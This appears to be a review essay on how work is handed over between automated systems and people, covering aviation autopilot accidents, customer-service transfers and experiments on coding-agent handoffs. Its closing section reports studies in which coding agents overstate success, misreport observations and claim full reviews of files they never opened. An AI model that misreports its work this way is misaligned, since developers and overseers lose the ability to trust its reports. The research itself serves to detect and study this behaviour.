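*P* = 1 − (rooms still possible) / (rooms to search without a report)

of the full credit for that location. Narrowing five rooms to two earns 0.6, and naming the right room earns full credit. Separately, each false statement costs as much as the search it could cause. The combined cost adds the searching that remains to three times the cost of false statements, because a successor who goes to the wrong room still has to start searching afterwards. Bishop and colleagues chose the factor of three by hand.

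| Report | Median cost of false statements | Median combined cost |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own report | 135.7 | 1,150.5 |
| Log alone | 0 | 274.7 |
| Both sources, with the six-step method (selective version) | 45.7 | 370.2 |
| Both sources, summarised directly by a language model | 180.0 | 773.2 |

The selective report saved a median of 548.6 units of searching, compared with 158.9 for the students' own reports. It also saved significantly more than the log-only report, but the log-only report had a lower combined cost because it contained almost no errors. Many of the false statements in the combined reports came from students who misremembered names and places, and the log could not always correct them. Whether to include a worker's account therefore depends on how much worse a false statement is than a missing one. In a coding agent's report, a false claim that a backup exists could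 do far more than three times as much harm as saying nothing.

The selective version also supports the argument from common ground. It included about 52% of the available facts, compared with 68% in the exhaustive version, but saved about as much searching. It saved 2.64 units per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 1.56 for the exhaustive version.

The six-step method clearly outperformed a direct summary only when both used GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model. When Bishop and colleagues repeated the comparison with the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, the direct summary had a combined cost of 203.2 and the six-step method 233.2. The newer model apparently reconciled the two sources without help. The six-step method still lets a person inspect each conflict, which may justify using it in a hospital. But the finished reports in this experiment did not show where each fact came from,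 so their readers would not have benefited from the chance to inspect conflicts.

No recipient resumed any of the 13 tasks. The scores estimate how much searching a reader could avoid by using every correct statement, but a real reader might overlook half of them. The scores also exclude advice, which a newcomer might value highly and which the method mostly discards. On average, 35% of the clauses in the students' reports passed on something the students had learned, such as to check the waiting rooms, while 56% described the current state.

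### Passing a customer to a person

When a customer-service chatbot cannot resolve a request, it passes the conversation to an employee. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, summarises common design advice for these transfers. The chatbot should offer the transfer before the customer has to ask repeatedly, and explain why it is happening. The employee should receive a readable summary of the conversation, the customer's details and every action the chatbot took or attempted.

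Customer service handovers aim to ensure that customers never have to repeat themselves. That is a reasonable test of the service, but it doesn't reliably show whether the employee understands the problem. An employee may already have the order number and still misunderstand why two refunds failed.

Xu designed a program that watches an agent and hands the task to a person when the agent seems stuck, for example after it has made the same request several times. The person receives the full chat log, the original request, any partial results and the current state of the task. They also receive a short summary of what the agent was attempting and what triggered the transfer.

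The monitored agent succeeded in 83.6% of 517 runs, compared with 75.8% of 512 runs without monitoring. Handovers cannot explain this improvement, because only three took place and only one ended in success. The monitored runs lasted about 0.0001 seconds on average, far too short for a language model to respond, so they were probably simulated. Xu did not measure what any person understood after a transfer.

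Bishop and colleagues found a similar gap in industrial tools that fill in shift logs automatically or turn a worker's speech into a report. Most accounts of these tools come from the industry itself and describe faster, more complete records, but they do not measure what the next shift still has to find out.

### What people do with a summary when they return

*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested people who returned to an agent's unfinished work. Thirty people solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers told the agent to make two random errors in each column of 16 scores, so people had to check its work and correct it. Participants earned 3 points for each correct score and lost 12 for each wrong one.

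All participants tried three ways of following the agent, with two eight-minute sessions for each. The first was an ordinary chat window. The second added a small text display that stayed visible during the arithmetic. The third was Sidekick, whose display also showed a thumbnail of the agent's screen and changed colour when the agent seemed to be in trouble. When participants returned to the spreadsheet, Sidekick paused the agent and replayed its recent actions with a spoken summary. While participants watched the agent work, Sidekick described each step aloud.

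| Average per session | Chat | Text display | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet errors | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Spreadsheet score | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Total score, including arithmetic | 148.3 | 138.9 | 162.6 |

Participants left significantly fewer spreadsheet errors with Sidekick than with either alternative. Their total score was clearly higher than with the text display, but the difference from chat was only marginally significant (*p* = .079). Replacing a wrong score with a correct one was worth 15 points, so the 1.2 fewer errors with Sidekick than with chat were worth 18 points, almost all of the 19.5-point difference in spreadsheet score. Participants did not check the agent significantly more often or for longer with Sidekick, so they seem to have used their checks better.

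The experiment cannot show how much the summary contributed, because participants received all of Sidekick's features together. In interviews, 21 of them praised the colour cues. But the display turned yellow only after more than three failed actions in a row, so two isolated wrong scores would not necessarily have changed it. The replay, or the highlighting of the cells the agent had filled most recently, may have been more useful for finding such errors. Testing a group with the replay but no colour cues would help to settle this.

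The poor results with the text display also suggest that more information can do harm. Its colour never changed, and one participant said this "made it seem everything was fine". Others found it too slow to read while they were calculating. A status line that looks the same even when something is wrong could falsely reassure a developer in the same way.

Correcting a spreadsheet is also easier than most tasks people take over from automated systems. Participants could do the whole task themselves and had a reference table with the right answers, so they could correct a number without knowing why the agent had typed it.

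### A sample report

The following report covers the booking program after the agent has stopped with three files edited and one test failing. It separates facts that a log can confirm from the agent's own account. Bishop and colleagues recommend this separation for the parts of a report that come from a person.

| Line of the report | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|
| **Goal:** Store all dates in the new format without losing existing bookings. | The second half is a constraint. Without it, a developer could make every test pass and still destroy data. |
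| **Warning:** Do not update the invoice module yet. Existing bookings would become unreadable. | This gives the meaning of the current state. It comes early because the failing test invites exactly this mistake, much as I-PASS begins with how ill the patient is. |
| **State (from the log):** Three files use the new format. The invoice module uses the old one, and its test fails. The date library is now version 3; it was version 2. | The library upgrade is easy to miss because it does not appear in the three edited files. |
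| **Tried (from the log):** Converting old bookings when the program loads them. This failed for bookings with no time zone, and the agent undid it. | The developer might otherwise spend an hour on the same idea. The cause of the failure also suggests what a better attempt must handle. |
| **Reason (agent's account):** Removed the check on booking dates at 10:14 as a temporary workaround. It needs to go back. | The log confirms the removal and the time, but not the purpose. The label tells the developer that the reason may need checking. |
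| **Not checked:** Whether reminder emails work with version 3 of the library. No test covers them. | Silence about the emails would look the same as success. |
| **Next:** Decide which time zone applies to old bookings that lack one. Then convert a copy of the bookings, update the invoice module, restore the check and run the tests. | The first step is a decision that the agent could not make. The order prevents the mistake in the warning. |
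| **If the conversion fails:** Keep the original bookings and leave the invoice module unchanged. | A contingency plan lets the developer stop safely without understanding the whole program first. |
| **Before you edit:** Write down what would happen to an old booking if you updated the invoice module now. | This replaces the receiver's synthesis in I-PASS. A developer who cannot answer needs to read more before starting. |

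The report leaves out most of what the agent did, including the individual lines it edited, because the developer can see those in a diff. It instead includes facts that would take longer to rediscover. A developer who wrote the booking program might want only the warning, the library version and the missing time zones, while a newcomer might also need to know where the program stores bookings.

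## Automation that hides a problem until it gives up

A handover report like the one for the booking program is useful only if the agent detected its own difficulties and the task can wait while the developer reads. With an autopilot, both conditions may fail. It can correct for a growing fault so smoothly that the crew see nothing unusual, then disconnect when the fault becomes too large. The pilots take over an aircraft that is already going out of control, with no information about how it got there.

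### How a controller hides a fault

An autopilot compares the aircraft's bank angle (its tilt to one side) with the angle it should be holding, and moves the controls until the two match. It makes the same correction whether a gust or a failing engine has pushed the wing down. The main display shows the bank angle, which stays where it should be, but not how much the autopilot is correcting to keep it there.

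Suppose that cancelling a fault takes a correction of size *d*, and that the autopilot can apply at most *L*. The part of the fault that still acts on the aircraft is

- 0 while *d* is no greater than *L*
- *d* − *L* once *d* exceeds *L*
- *d* as soon as the autopilot disconnects.

The aircraft therefore flies normally while the fault grows from nothing to *L*. Once the fault exceeds *L*, the aircraft starts to drift, slowly at first because only the excess acts on it. When the autopilot disconnects, the whole fault acts at once, and the pilot must immediately make a correction that they never felt building up.

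A China Airlines Boeing 747 went through this sequence in February 1985. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the flight from its data recorder. According to the board's report, *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP, N4522V, 300 Nautical Miles Northwest of San Francisco* (1986), the outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three and lost power completely a minute and a half later. The remaining engines pushed the nose to the right. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder. It could only roll the aircraft to the left, by turning the control wheel up to 22.9 degrees.

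| Time | Control wheel | Share of the autopilot's limit | Bank angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 31% | About 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 87% | About 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | 100% | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | 100% | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 96% | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 87% | 64° right |

At 10:14:50 the captain disconnected the autopilot himself because he was worried about the falling airspeed and wanted to lower the nose faster. The aircraft rolled through almost a full circle and fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously injured.

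For the first few minutes, the captain's instruments gave him little reason to suspect a control problem. The wings were nearly level, and the heading had changed only about 4 degrees by 10:14:00. Apart from the airspeed, only the position of the control wheel showed that the situation was getting worse. He did not routinely look at the wheel, and he was not holding it.

The autopilot had hidden the early part of the problem, but in the last 50 seconds his attitude display (the instrument that shows pitch and bank) correctly showed the aircraft rolling to the right. The display was next to the airspeed indicator, yet the NTSB concluded that he missed the roll because he was by then looking almost only at the speed. When he did look at the attitude display, its horizon line was turning so fast that he and the first officer thought their instruments had failed.

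### Fourteen seconds on Comair 3272

Unlike the China Airlines captain, the crew of Comair flight 3272 did not choose when to take over. In January 1997 their Embraer EMB-120, a twin-propeller airliner with 29 people on board, was descending through cloud towards Detroit with the autopilot on. The NTSB concluded in *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) that a thin, rough layer of ice had probably formed on the wings, perhaps too thin for the pilots to notice. An air traffic controller told them to slow to 150 knots and then to turn left.

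The autopilot normally banked no more than about 25 degrees in a turn and disconnected automatically at 45 degrees, with no alarm sounding between those angles.

| Seconds from disconnection | Aircraft and autopilot | What the crew could see or hear |
|---|---|---|
| −14 | The bank reaches 23° left, and the autopilot starts turning the wheel to the right. | An ordinary left turn at 156 knots |
| −8 | The bank passes 30° and keeps growing. | A slightly steep turn, and a whirring noise like that of the trim motor |
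| −3 | The aircraft is still slowing. | The captain points out the low-speed indicator. |
| 0 | The bank passes 45° and the autopilot disconnects at 146 knots. | Three chimes and the word "autopilot" |
| +2 | The bank reaches about 140°, so the aircraft is nearly upside down. | The wheel has swung from 18° right to 19° left. |
| +5 | The nose is almost 50° below the horizon. | The first "bank angle" warning |
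| +16 | The cockpit recording ends. | |

Nobody survived. The NTSB found that the pilots responded within a second of the disconnection, much faster than the 2.72-second average in the driving studies. But the disconnection also removed the autopilot's correction, and the aircraft rolled a further 95 degrees in less than two seconds. Later simulator tests indicated that the pilots could have prevented the loss of control by reducing the angle at which the wings met the air, but only until the autopilot disconnected. In the terms used for cars, their time budget after the disconnection was therefore zero.

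The pilots had some chance of noticing the problem earlier. The wheel was turning right while the aircraft banked left, which is unusual in a steady turn. The NTSB judged this sign too gradual and too brief to prompt the forceful response needed, especially while the pilots were dealing with their speed. A pilot resting a hand lightly on the wheel would have been more likely to notice it move. One flying manually would also have felt the growing force needed to stop the aircraft rolling further.

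The ice made another warning useless. A wing stalls, or loses much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. On this aircraft the control column starts to shake at about 10 degrees, well before a clean wing stalls at 18. In wind-tunnel tests that the NTSB cites, a wing section with thin, rough ice and a small ridge could stall at 5 or 6 degrees. The ice had lowered the stall angle below the fixed warning threshold, so the aircraft was out of control before the column shook.

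The certification guidance of the time allowed a delay of three seconds between an autopilot malfunction and the pilot's correction in cruise, and one second when manoeuvring or on a low approach. The Comair pilots would have met even the shorter limit. But the guidance was about malfunctions, and the NTSB found that this autopilot appeared to be working normally. Testing only for malfunctions will miss the danger from an autopilot that works properly on a damaged or icy aircraft.

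### A handback that the crew noticed but did not understand

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board. The accident began with a fault that the autopilot did not hide. According to the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections.

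The pilots' own control inputs then destabilised the flight path. They did not connect the loss of airspeed information with the procedure for it, and Flying's *The Final Chapter* adds that they neither diagnosed the stall that followed nor recovered from it. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) notes that the captain had left two copilots at the controls before the trouble started. The investigators described the crew as "completely surprised", according to Flying.

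The two crews needed different help. An earlier alarm could have helped the Comair pilots, who did not notice that their aircraft was rolling out of control until it was too late. The Air France pilots knew at once that something was wrong but did not understand what. They needed to know that the speed readings were unreliable and that the aircraft was still flying steadily. A louder alarm would not have given them this information, and an earlier one would have helped little because the aircraft became unstable only after the handback.

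### What an accident can prove

Investigators can use flight recorder data to prove, second by second, that an autopilot hid a fault on a particular flight, but not to work out how often this happens or how often it ends badly. The China Airlines aircraft had lost power on the same engine on two flights in the four days before the accident, and both times the crew restarted it and carried on. Investigators seldom study flights like those, so nobody knows how many crews notice a masked fault in time.

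The NTSB compared the Comair accident with Westair flight 7233, another EMB-120 flight in icing conditions. The Westair pilots felt a shudder and disconnected the autopilot before the aircraft had banked unusually far. It went through several rolls and lost 600 feet, but they recovered. This supports the view that taking over earlier helps. However, the Westair crew had also switched on their de-icing equipment, and the ice on the two aircraft may have been different, so two flights are not enough to tell whether the earlier takeover made the difference.

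EMB-120 aircraft had six icing-related incidents or accidents before the Comair crash. A year before the crash, an engineer at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had drafted a report on problems with using the autopilot in ice. The FAA's official explanation was that the crews had failed to switch on their de-icing equipment. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes this as a common pattern, in which people blame a failure on unreliable individuals in a system that otherwise worked as designed.

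Official findings of cause depend partly on what investigators choose to focus on. In both accidents the autopilot masked the approaching loss of control. In 1986 the NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. In 1998 it named the FAA's failures over icing standards, de-icing procedures and minimum airspeeds, and listed the crew's decision to fly slowly in ice as only a contributing factor. Counting such findings would therefore be a poor measure of how often automation causes accidents.

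The NTSB also concluded that the Comair pilots would likely have noticed the problem if they had been flying manually. The recorder data make this plausible, but they do not show that manual flying is safer overall, because it takes attention away from other tasks. AIN's *Icing and Autopilot related Incidents* quotes a later recommendation, made after a Saab 340 incident, that crews fly manually in ice except during intermittent periods of high workload. Approaches are often busy, so this exception could cover moments like the one when the Comair crew lost control.

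### Losing track of the mode

People can also misunderstand automation when there is no fault to hide. Most autopilots have several modes, which determine how they respond to an instruction. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in a book on human error, defines a mode error as an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the current one. This can happen only if the person has lost track of the mode and the machine treats the same input differently in each mode. The Strasbourg crew may have made this error when they entered a descent rate instead of an angle.

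Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode*, argue that each mode added to make automation more flexible gives the supervisor more to learn before the flight and more to track during it, including which mode is active and what it is doing to the aircraft. They draw on a series of studies of airline pilots using computerised cockpits, and conclude that adding modes without helping supervisors meet these demands creates new kinds of error.

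The EMB-120's manufacturer, for example, advised pilots in icing conditions to press a button that halved the autopilot's maximum bank to 12.5 degrees. But the setting applied only to the steering mode active at the time. When the autopilot changed from following a heading to following the approach path, it went back to the full bank limit until the pilot pressed the button again. A pilot who remembered pressing the button could therefore wrongly expect the next turn to be gentle. The NTSB doubted that the setting would keep crews safe, partly because they would have to press the button again during the busiest part of the flight.

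Turning a selector to "off" can disable only part of an automated system. About 20 seconds before he disconnected the autopilot, the China Airlines captain turned a selector to "off" so that he could lower the nose. The autopilot stopped holding the altitude but kept controlling the roll, where it had already reached its limit. The NTSB did not call this a mode error, and the captain may have known what the selector did. Someone who did not know could easily think they had taken over the whole task.

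### Remote operators

Some automated vehicles hand problems over to an operator in a distant control room. Even when the automation hides nothing, the operator has limited information. Cameras show the road, but an ordinary video link does not let the operator feel the steering pull or a wheel slide on ice. The NTSB thought the Comair pilots would have felt similar physical cues if they had been flying manually.

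The link also adds delay. Suppose the picture takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator and the steering command takes 0.1 seconds to return. At 50 km/h, the car travels 4.2 metres between the camera recording a hazard and the wheels responding, even if the operator reacts instantly. If the operator also needs 2.72 seconds to take over, the car travels another 38 metres. For a single emergency response, getting the operator ready therefore matters more than the delay. In continuous steering, however, the delay affects every correction, and an operator reacting to an old picture can easily steer too far.

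These problems are less urgent if the operator only advises a stationary vehicle, for example by confirming that it may pass a parked lorry. The operator then has time, but still has to know what the vehicle has failed to recognise and whether anything is hidden from its cameras.

### Showing how hard the system is working

In March 2001 the autopilot of another Comair EMB-120 kept trimming the nose up in icing conditions as the aircraft slowed, then suddenly disconnected. The aircraft descended from 17,000 to 10,000 feet before the pilots regained control. AIN reports that investigators learned Comair's EMB-120 pilots habitually rested a leg against the trim wheel to feel the autopilot move it.

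A display could provide the same information more reliably. On the China Airlines flight, a gauge showing how much of its limit the autopilot was using would have read 87% at 10:13:10, when the wings were still almost level. That was 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and 100 seconds before the captain disconnected it. The gauge would have given him a reason to look for the cause, though it would not have identified it.

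Such a gauge would also rise briefly in turbulence, and crews may learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. The maker of the Comair aircraft's ground-proximity warning system had first set the bank warning at 40 degrees, but the FAA required 50 to avoid false alarms during training manoeuvres. The autopilot disconnected at 45, so the warning could only come afterwards. The maker told the NTSB that lowering the threshold to 30 or 35 degrees while the autopilot was on would be fairly simple. A 30-degree threshold would have given the crew about eight seconds' warning instead of none. The NTSB recommended an alarm whenever the bank exceeds the autopilot's limit, but said only that this "might" have saved the flight.

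Another remedy is to return control sooner. The FAA ordered operators of the Mitsubishi MU-2, a smaller turboprop, to fit a system that disconnects the autopilot before the aircraft stalls, according to AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009). The pilot then takes over an aircraft that still responds normally. But an early disconnection can interrupt the crew for a problem the autopilot could have handled, and, as on Air France 447, they may not understand why the autopilot disconnected.

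Researchers who study robots and unmanned vehicles have a broader proposal. The situation-awareness-based transparency model divides what a system should display into three levels, which roughly follow Endsley's. For the Comair autopilot, they might look like this:

| Level | What the system shows | Possible message |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State | What it is doing and trying to achieve | Turning left, with the wheel 10° to the right |
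| 2. Reasons | Why it is doing it | The aircraft is rolling left more than commanded. |
| 3. Forecast | What it expects, and how sure it is | The bank will reach the disconnection limit in about eight seconds. |

The second message leaves out the real reason, the ice, because the autopilot had no measurement of it. A display can show all of the system's reasoning and still omit a cause the system cannot detect.

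Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles using a program that recommended two plans for each mission. The program's first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions. When the program showed more of its reasoning and forecasts, people made better decisions without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. A systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, also found promising effects on awareness and performance without a general increase in workload.

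Mercado's participants could compare the two plans before anything happened, and none had to take over a vehicle that was already going out of control. The experiment shows that transparency helps people reject bad advice, but not whether it would help them in a sudden handback, when a crew with eight seconds might have time to read one short message but not three. To find out, researchers would have to let a fault grow while the controller compensates for it, vary what the display shows, and measure when people notice the fault and whether they recover.

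## Taking over an AI agent's work when its history is missing or misreported

A developer who takes over from a coding agent can usually read every file before changing anything, unlike a flight crew whose autopilot has just disconnected. But the developer has to learn the history of the work from a record that may be incomplete or wrong.

### What the files show and what they leave out

If the agent changing the booking program stops without leaving a report, the developer can start with the diff. The table shows how much of the agent's work the developer could recover from the repository.

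| What the agent did | What the repository shows |
|---|---|
| Edited three files to use the new date format | Every changed line, but not the reason for it |
| Tried converting old bookings as the program loads them, failed, and undid the change | Nothing |
| Assumed that reminder emails work with version 3 of the date library | Nothing, because the email code has not changed |
| Wrote a small script to try out an idea and forgot to delete it | A new file that the program may or may not need |
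| Installed version 3 of the date library | The new version, but only if the agent also updated the project's list of libraries |
| Converted the dates in a shared test database | Nothing, because the database is outside the repository |

Not knowing about the abandoned conversion may waste the most time, because it is one of the first ideas a developer is likely to try. Experiments can fill some of the other gaps. Running the tests shows that the invoice module fails, and removing the script shows whether any test depends on it. But reading the code will not reveal that the test database has changed.

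Changes outside the repository matter most when nobody can reverse them. *Do Not Restart* (2026) discusses a case where one agent pays an invoice before another takes over, and the successor may pay it again. Neither the original request nor the state of the task necessarily shows what is left to do. A decision can also bind the successor before anyone has acted on it. If the user has confirmed which invoice to pay, the successor needs to know that, and the only evidence may be in the earlier conversation.

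### The cost of rediscovering the work

*Handoff Debt*, which KC and Budathoki published in June 2026, measures how much a missing history costs. They took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source projects with official tests for each solution. The tasks came from difficulty levels between 15 minutes and four hours. An agent running the AI model Qwen began each task, and the researchers interrupted it at up to three points:

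- after its first edit to the source code (75 tasks)
- after the first test or build result that followed an edit (75 tasks)
- after its first edit following a failed test (31 tasks)

This gave 181 handover points. At each one, the researchers froze the repository and gave a successor the original task with one of four views of the partial work. The first view was the files alone. The second added the *raw trace*, a log of the first agent's commands, edits, messages and results. The third added *summary notes*, which a model wrote in prose from the log. The fourth added *structured notes* with fixed fields. A program filled in facts such as the changed files and the latest test result, and a model wrote the rest, including what remained uncertain and what to do next.

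Three models (Qwen again, Gemma and Devstral) took over from each of the 181 points with each of the four views, for a total of 2,172 runs. The table gives their effort in *events*, meaning the successor's actions and tool results.

| View | Median length of first prompt (characters) | Median events: Qwen, Gemma, Devstral | Tasks solved: Qwen, Gemma, Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files alone | 7,200 | 99, 49, 175 | 46.4%, 42.5%, 34.3% |
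| Raw trace | 87,000 | 41, 21, 73 | 52.5%, 49.2%, 49.2% |
| Summary notes | 9,800 | 53, 33, 123 | 51.4%, 44.2%, 43.6% |
| Structured notes | 10,000 | 55, 39, 125 | 50.8%, 43.6%, 44.8% |

Every form of history reduced the median number of events, by 20% to 59%. The successors also processed 42% to 63% less text in total, even though the raw trace made the first prompt about 12 times longer. A model typically reprocesses the accumulated conversation at each step, so avoiding a few dozen steps saves a lot of processing.

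The gains in tasks solved were smaller and depended on the model. The raw trace produced a statistically significant improvement for all three successors, but the notes did so only for Devstral. With the raw trace, Qwen solved 17 tasks that it had failed with the files alone, but failed 6 that it had solved without the trace. Each combination ran only once, so some of these reversals are probably due to chance.

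Part of the benefit of history came from successors leaving finished work alone. At the 61 points where the repository already passed the official tests, Devstral broke it 14 times when it had only the files and once when it had summary notes. At the 110 points where the work was unfinished and nothing had broken, successors with only the files solved 14% to 24% of the tasks, and those with the best form of history solved 24% to 28%. History made these tasks take less work to continue, but most remained unsolved.

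Takeovers after a failed test took the most work. Successors given only the files needed a median of 122 events (Qwen), 63 (Gemma) and 191 (Devstral). The history they lacked included the failed test and the first agent's response to it. Giving successors the raw trace raised the share of tasks solved by 6 to 19 percentage points, but with 31 tasks, even the largest gain is only six more tasks solved. These tasks were probably harder than average, because the first agent had already failed a test on each one, so the missing history may account for only part of the extra work.

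History also saved effort in further tests. When the researchers repeated 40 of Qwen's takeovers three times, history reduced the median number of events by 43% to 59%. They also had Gemma and Devstral start the tasks, and the raw trace reduced events in all nine pairings of first agent and successor.

### Raw traces and notes

The raw trace saved the most events, but a person might prefer the structured notes. Compared with the files alone, the trace added about 80,000 characters to the prompt, or roughly 13,000 words. A developer reading 250 words a minute would need nearly an hour to finish it, and a log is harder to read than ordinary prose. The notes added fewer than 3,000 characters, which would take about two minutes to read. A developer is more likely to search a long log for words like "failed" than to read all of it, and could easily miss an attempt that the agent abandoned without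 an error.

Notes can omit what the successor needs. On one task from the testing tool pytest, Qwen succeeded with the raw trace and with the summary notes but failed with the structured notes, which did not make clear whether the tests had passed. On a task from the documentation tool Sphinx, only the structured notes led to a solution, because they identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the existing fix. KC and Budathoki also saw successors waste effort on failed approaches recorded in the raw trace. A developer could get some of the benefits of both notes and trace by using short notes that link each claim to the relevant lines of the trace.

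All the successors in *Handoff Debt* were AI models. The experiment shows that the history contained useful information that the files lacked, but not that a person would understand the work after reading the history. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with human successors. Such a study would need to record time as well as steps, and to test people's understanding of the work before they start editing, since developers can find it hard to explain even code they helped an agent write.

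When there isn't room for the whole log, what the successor receives instead can affect how well it continues the work. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, gave six models either the last part of a log or an equally long structured account of the facts, decisions and completed actions. In 217 of their 300 tasks about finding relevant code, the log named at least one relevant file, but only in the earlier part that the shortened version left out. All six models found more of the relevant code with the structured account.

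In another 739 artificial tasks about continuing earlier work, five of the six models scored higher on average with the structured account, but all six did better still with the complete history. On tasks about unfinished coding work, the model that wrote the structured accounts also had information about which fields the successor would have to fill in, which somewhat favoured those accounts in the comparison. In tasks with an order service, Li and colleagues separately checked whether the successor reported that an address had been updated and whether it avoided updating it again. These results can differ because a successor can report that a step is complete and still repeat it.

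### Notes based on earlier notes

Long tasks may pass through several sessions, with each agent reading the last agent's notes and writing new ones. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the player must discover. In one condition, a single agent played eight times and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played once each and passed on a note of up to 300 characters, which is enough for a person who knows the rules to state them.

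All six models learned less in a chain of agents, where each agent left a note for the next, than as a single agent. After eight agents, the chain had reached about the level that the single agent reached after four games, mainly because each agent wrote its note from only the previous note and one new game. When agents could also read the full record of earlier games, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. One model's notes then contained 47% of the rules instead of 24%. Asking agents to record evidence or keep a list of confirmed findings made little difference.

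An agent that has encountered only one failure may leave out a detail that would explain the next one, because it is not yet clear which details matter. Liu therefore recommends writing each summary from the full record. For the booking program, this means keeping every session's log even when the latest report looks complete.

People may be better at passing on this kind of knowledge. Liu's design follows a 2021 study by Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of eight people left each other messages about unfamiliar video games. The chains learned about as fast as individuals who could play as often as they liked. But that study used different games and each person played twice, so its results are not directly comparable with Liu's.

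A summary can also weaken a restriction. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes rewordings that turn a firm stop into a caveat, or a named person's duty into an optional check. In one condition, the summary left an unresolved approval for a later agent to handle. A separate model judged that 28.3% of 120 handovers had lost information about the restriction. For the booking program, "do not update the invoice module until someone has converted the old bookings" could become "consider converting the old bookings". A developer might then reasonably update the module first.

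### When more history makes things worse

In *Handoff Debt*, history usually helped successors solve tasks. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, found that it can also do harm. They used the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and switched models partway through, from weaker to stronger or the reverse. The successor always received the edited files. The table shows the average share of tasks solved across seven switching points.

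| History given to the successor | Weaker to stronger: Claude, GPT | Stronger to weaker: Claude, GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 69.2%, 67.5% | 65.6%, 81.0% |
| Summary by the first model | 71.8%, 68.8% | 66.8%, 79.8% |
| None | 72.4%, 79.7% | 60.9%, 75.4% |

Models that took over from a weaker model did best without any history, while those that took over from a stronger one did worst without it. One explanation is that a weaker model's mistakes mislead a stronger successor, whereas a stronger model's reasoning helps a weaker one. History still reduced the number of steps needed. When the stronger GPT model took over, runs averaged 18 steps with a summary and 25 without any history.

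How the researchers presented the history may partly explain the difference from *Handoff Debt*. KC and Budathoki told successors to treat it as notes from another agent and to verify important claims. Ganz and colleagues passed on the full history without telling the successor that another model had produced it. But a label alone is not enough to prevent the harm. Ganz and colleagues labeled their summaries as a previous agent's work, and the stronger GPT model still solved 11 percentage points fewer tasks with a summary than with no history.

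A developer taking over from a stuck agent may be in a similar position to the stronger model. If so, it could help to look at the code and form a view before reading the agent's explanation. No one has tested this with people.

An agent can also lose track of its own history. In *Switch-SWE*, Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had seven coding agents work on a task either without interruption or alternating with four other unfinished tasks from the same project. Each agent kept one continuous conversation and separate files for each task, yet the share of tasks solved was an average of 11.5 percentage points lower when alternating. Agents mixed up the requirements of different tasks or forgot how far they had got. An add-on that selected the relevant history and kept a short summary of each task raised the completion rate by 5.5 to 15.5 points. A developer who takes over from a session that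 covered several tasks could have the same trouble when reading its log.

### How often agents misreport their work

All of these experiments assume that the history is broadly true. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues checked that assumption against real conversations between developers and agents. They sampled 435 work reports and compared each claim with the record of what the agent had done before writing the report. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the record supported, and 57 contained three or more.

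Yang and colleagues also studied the kinds of errors in 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Some claims fit more than one category of error.

| Type of error | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but had sent them to the wrong repository. |
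| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported "All clean" from a line of output that showed only that a check had run. |
| Faulty explanations | 12.4% | An agent presented a possible cause of missing sound as the established cause. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy service was still running the old version. |

Most of these reports described some real work. That makes them harder to catch than pure inventions, because a developer who checks whether the tests passed or the service is running will find nothing wrong. The categories come from errors that users noticed, so subtler kinds may be more common than the table suggests. The 37% figure comes from a separate sample without this problem, but that sample covers only public projects whose developers agreed to share their logs.

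Review tasks allow a stricter test, because an agent's log shows which files it opened. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of documents or code. Everything fitted within the models' memory limits, and a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). The agent claimed a complete review in 53% of those incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in another 27%, and admitted it in only 20%.

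Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 77%, but they let the user know that someone still had to check the files. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so false claims are probably less common in everyday work than in the study.

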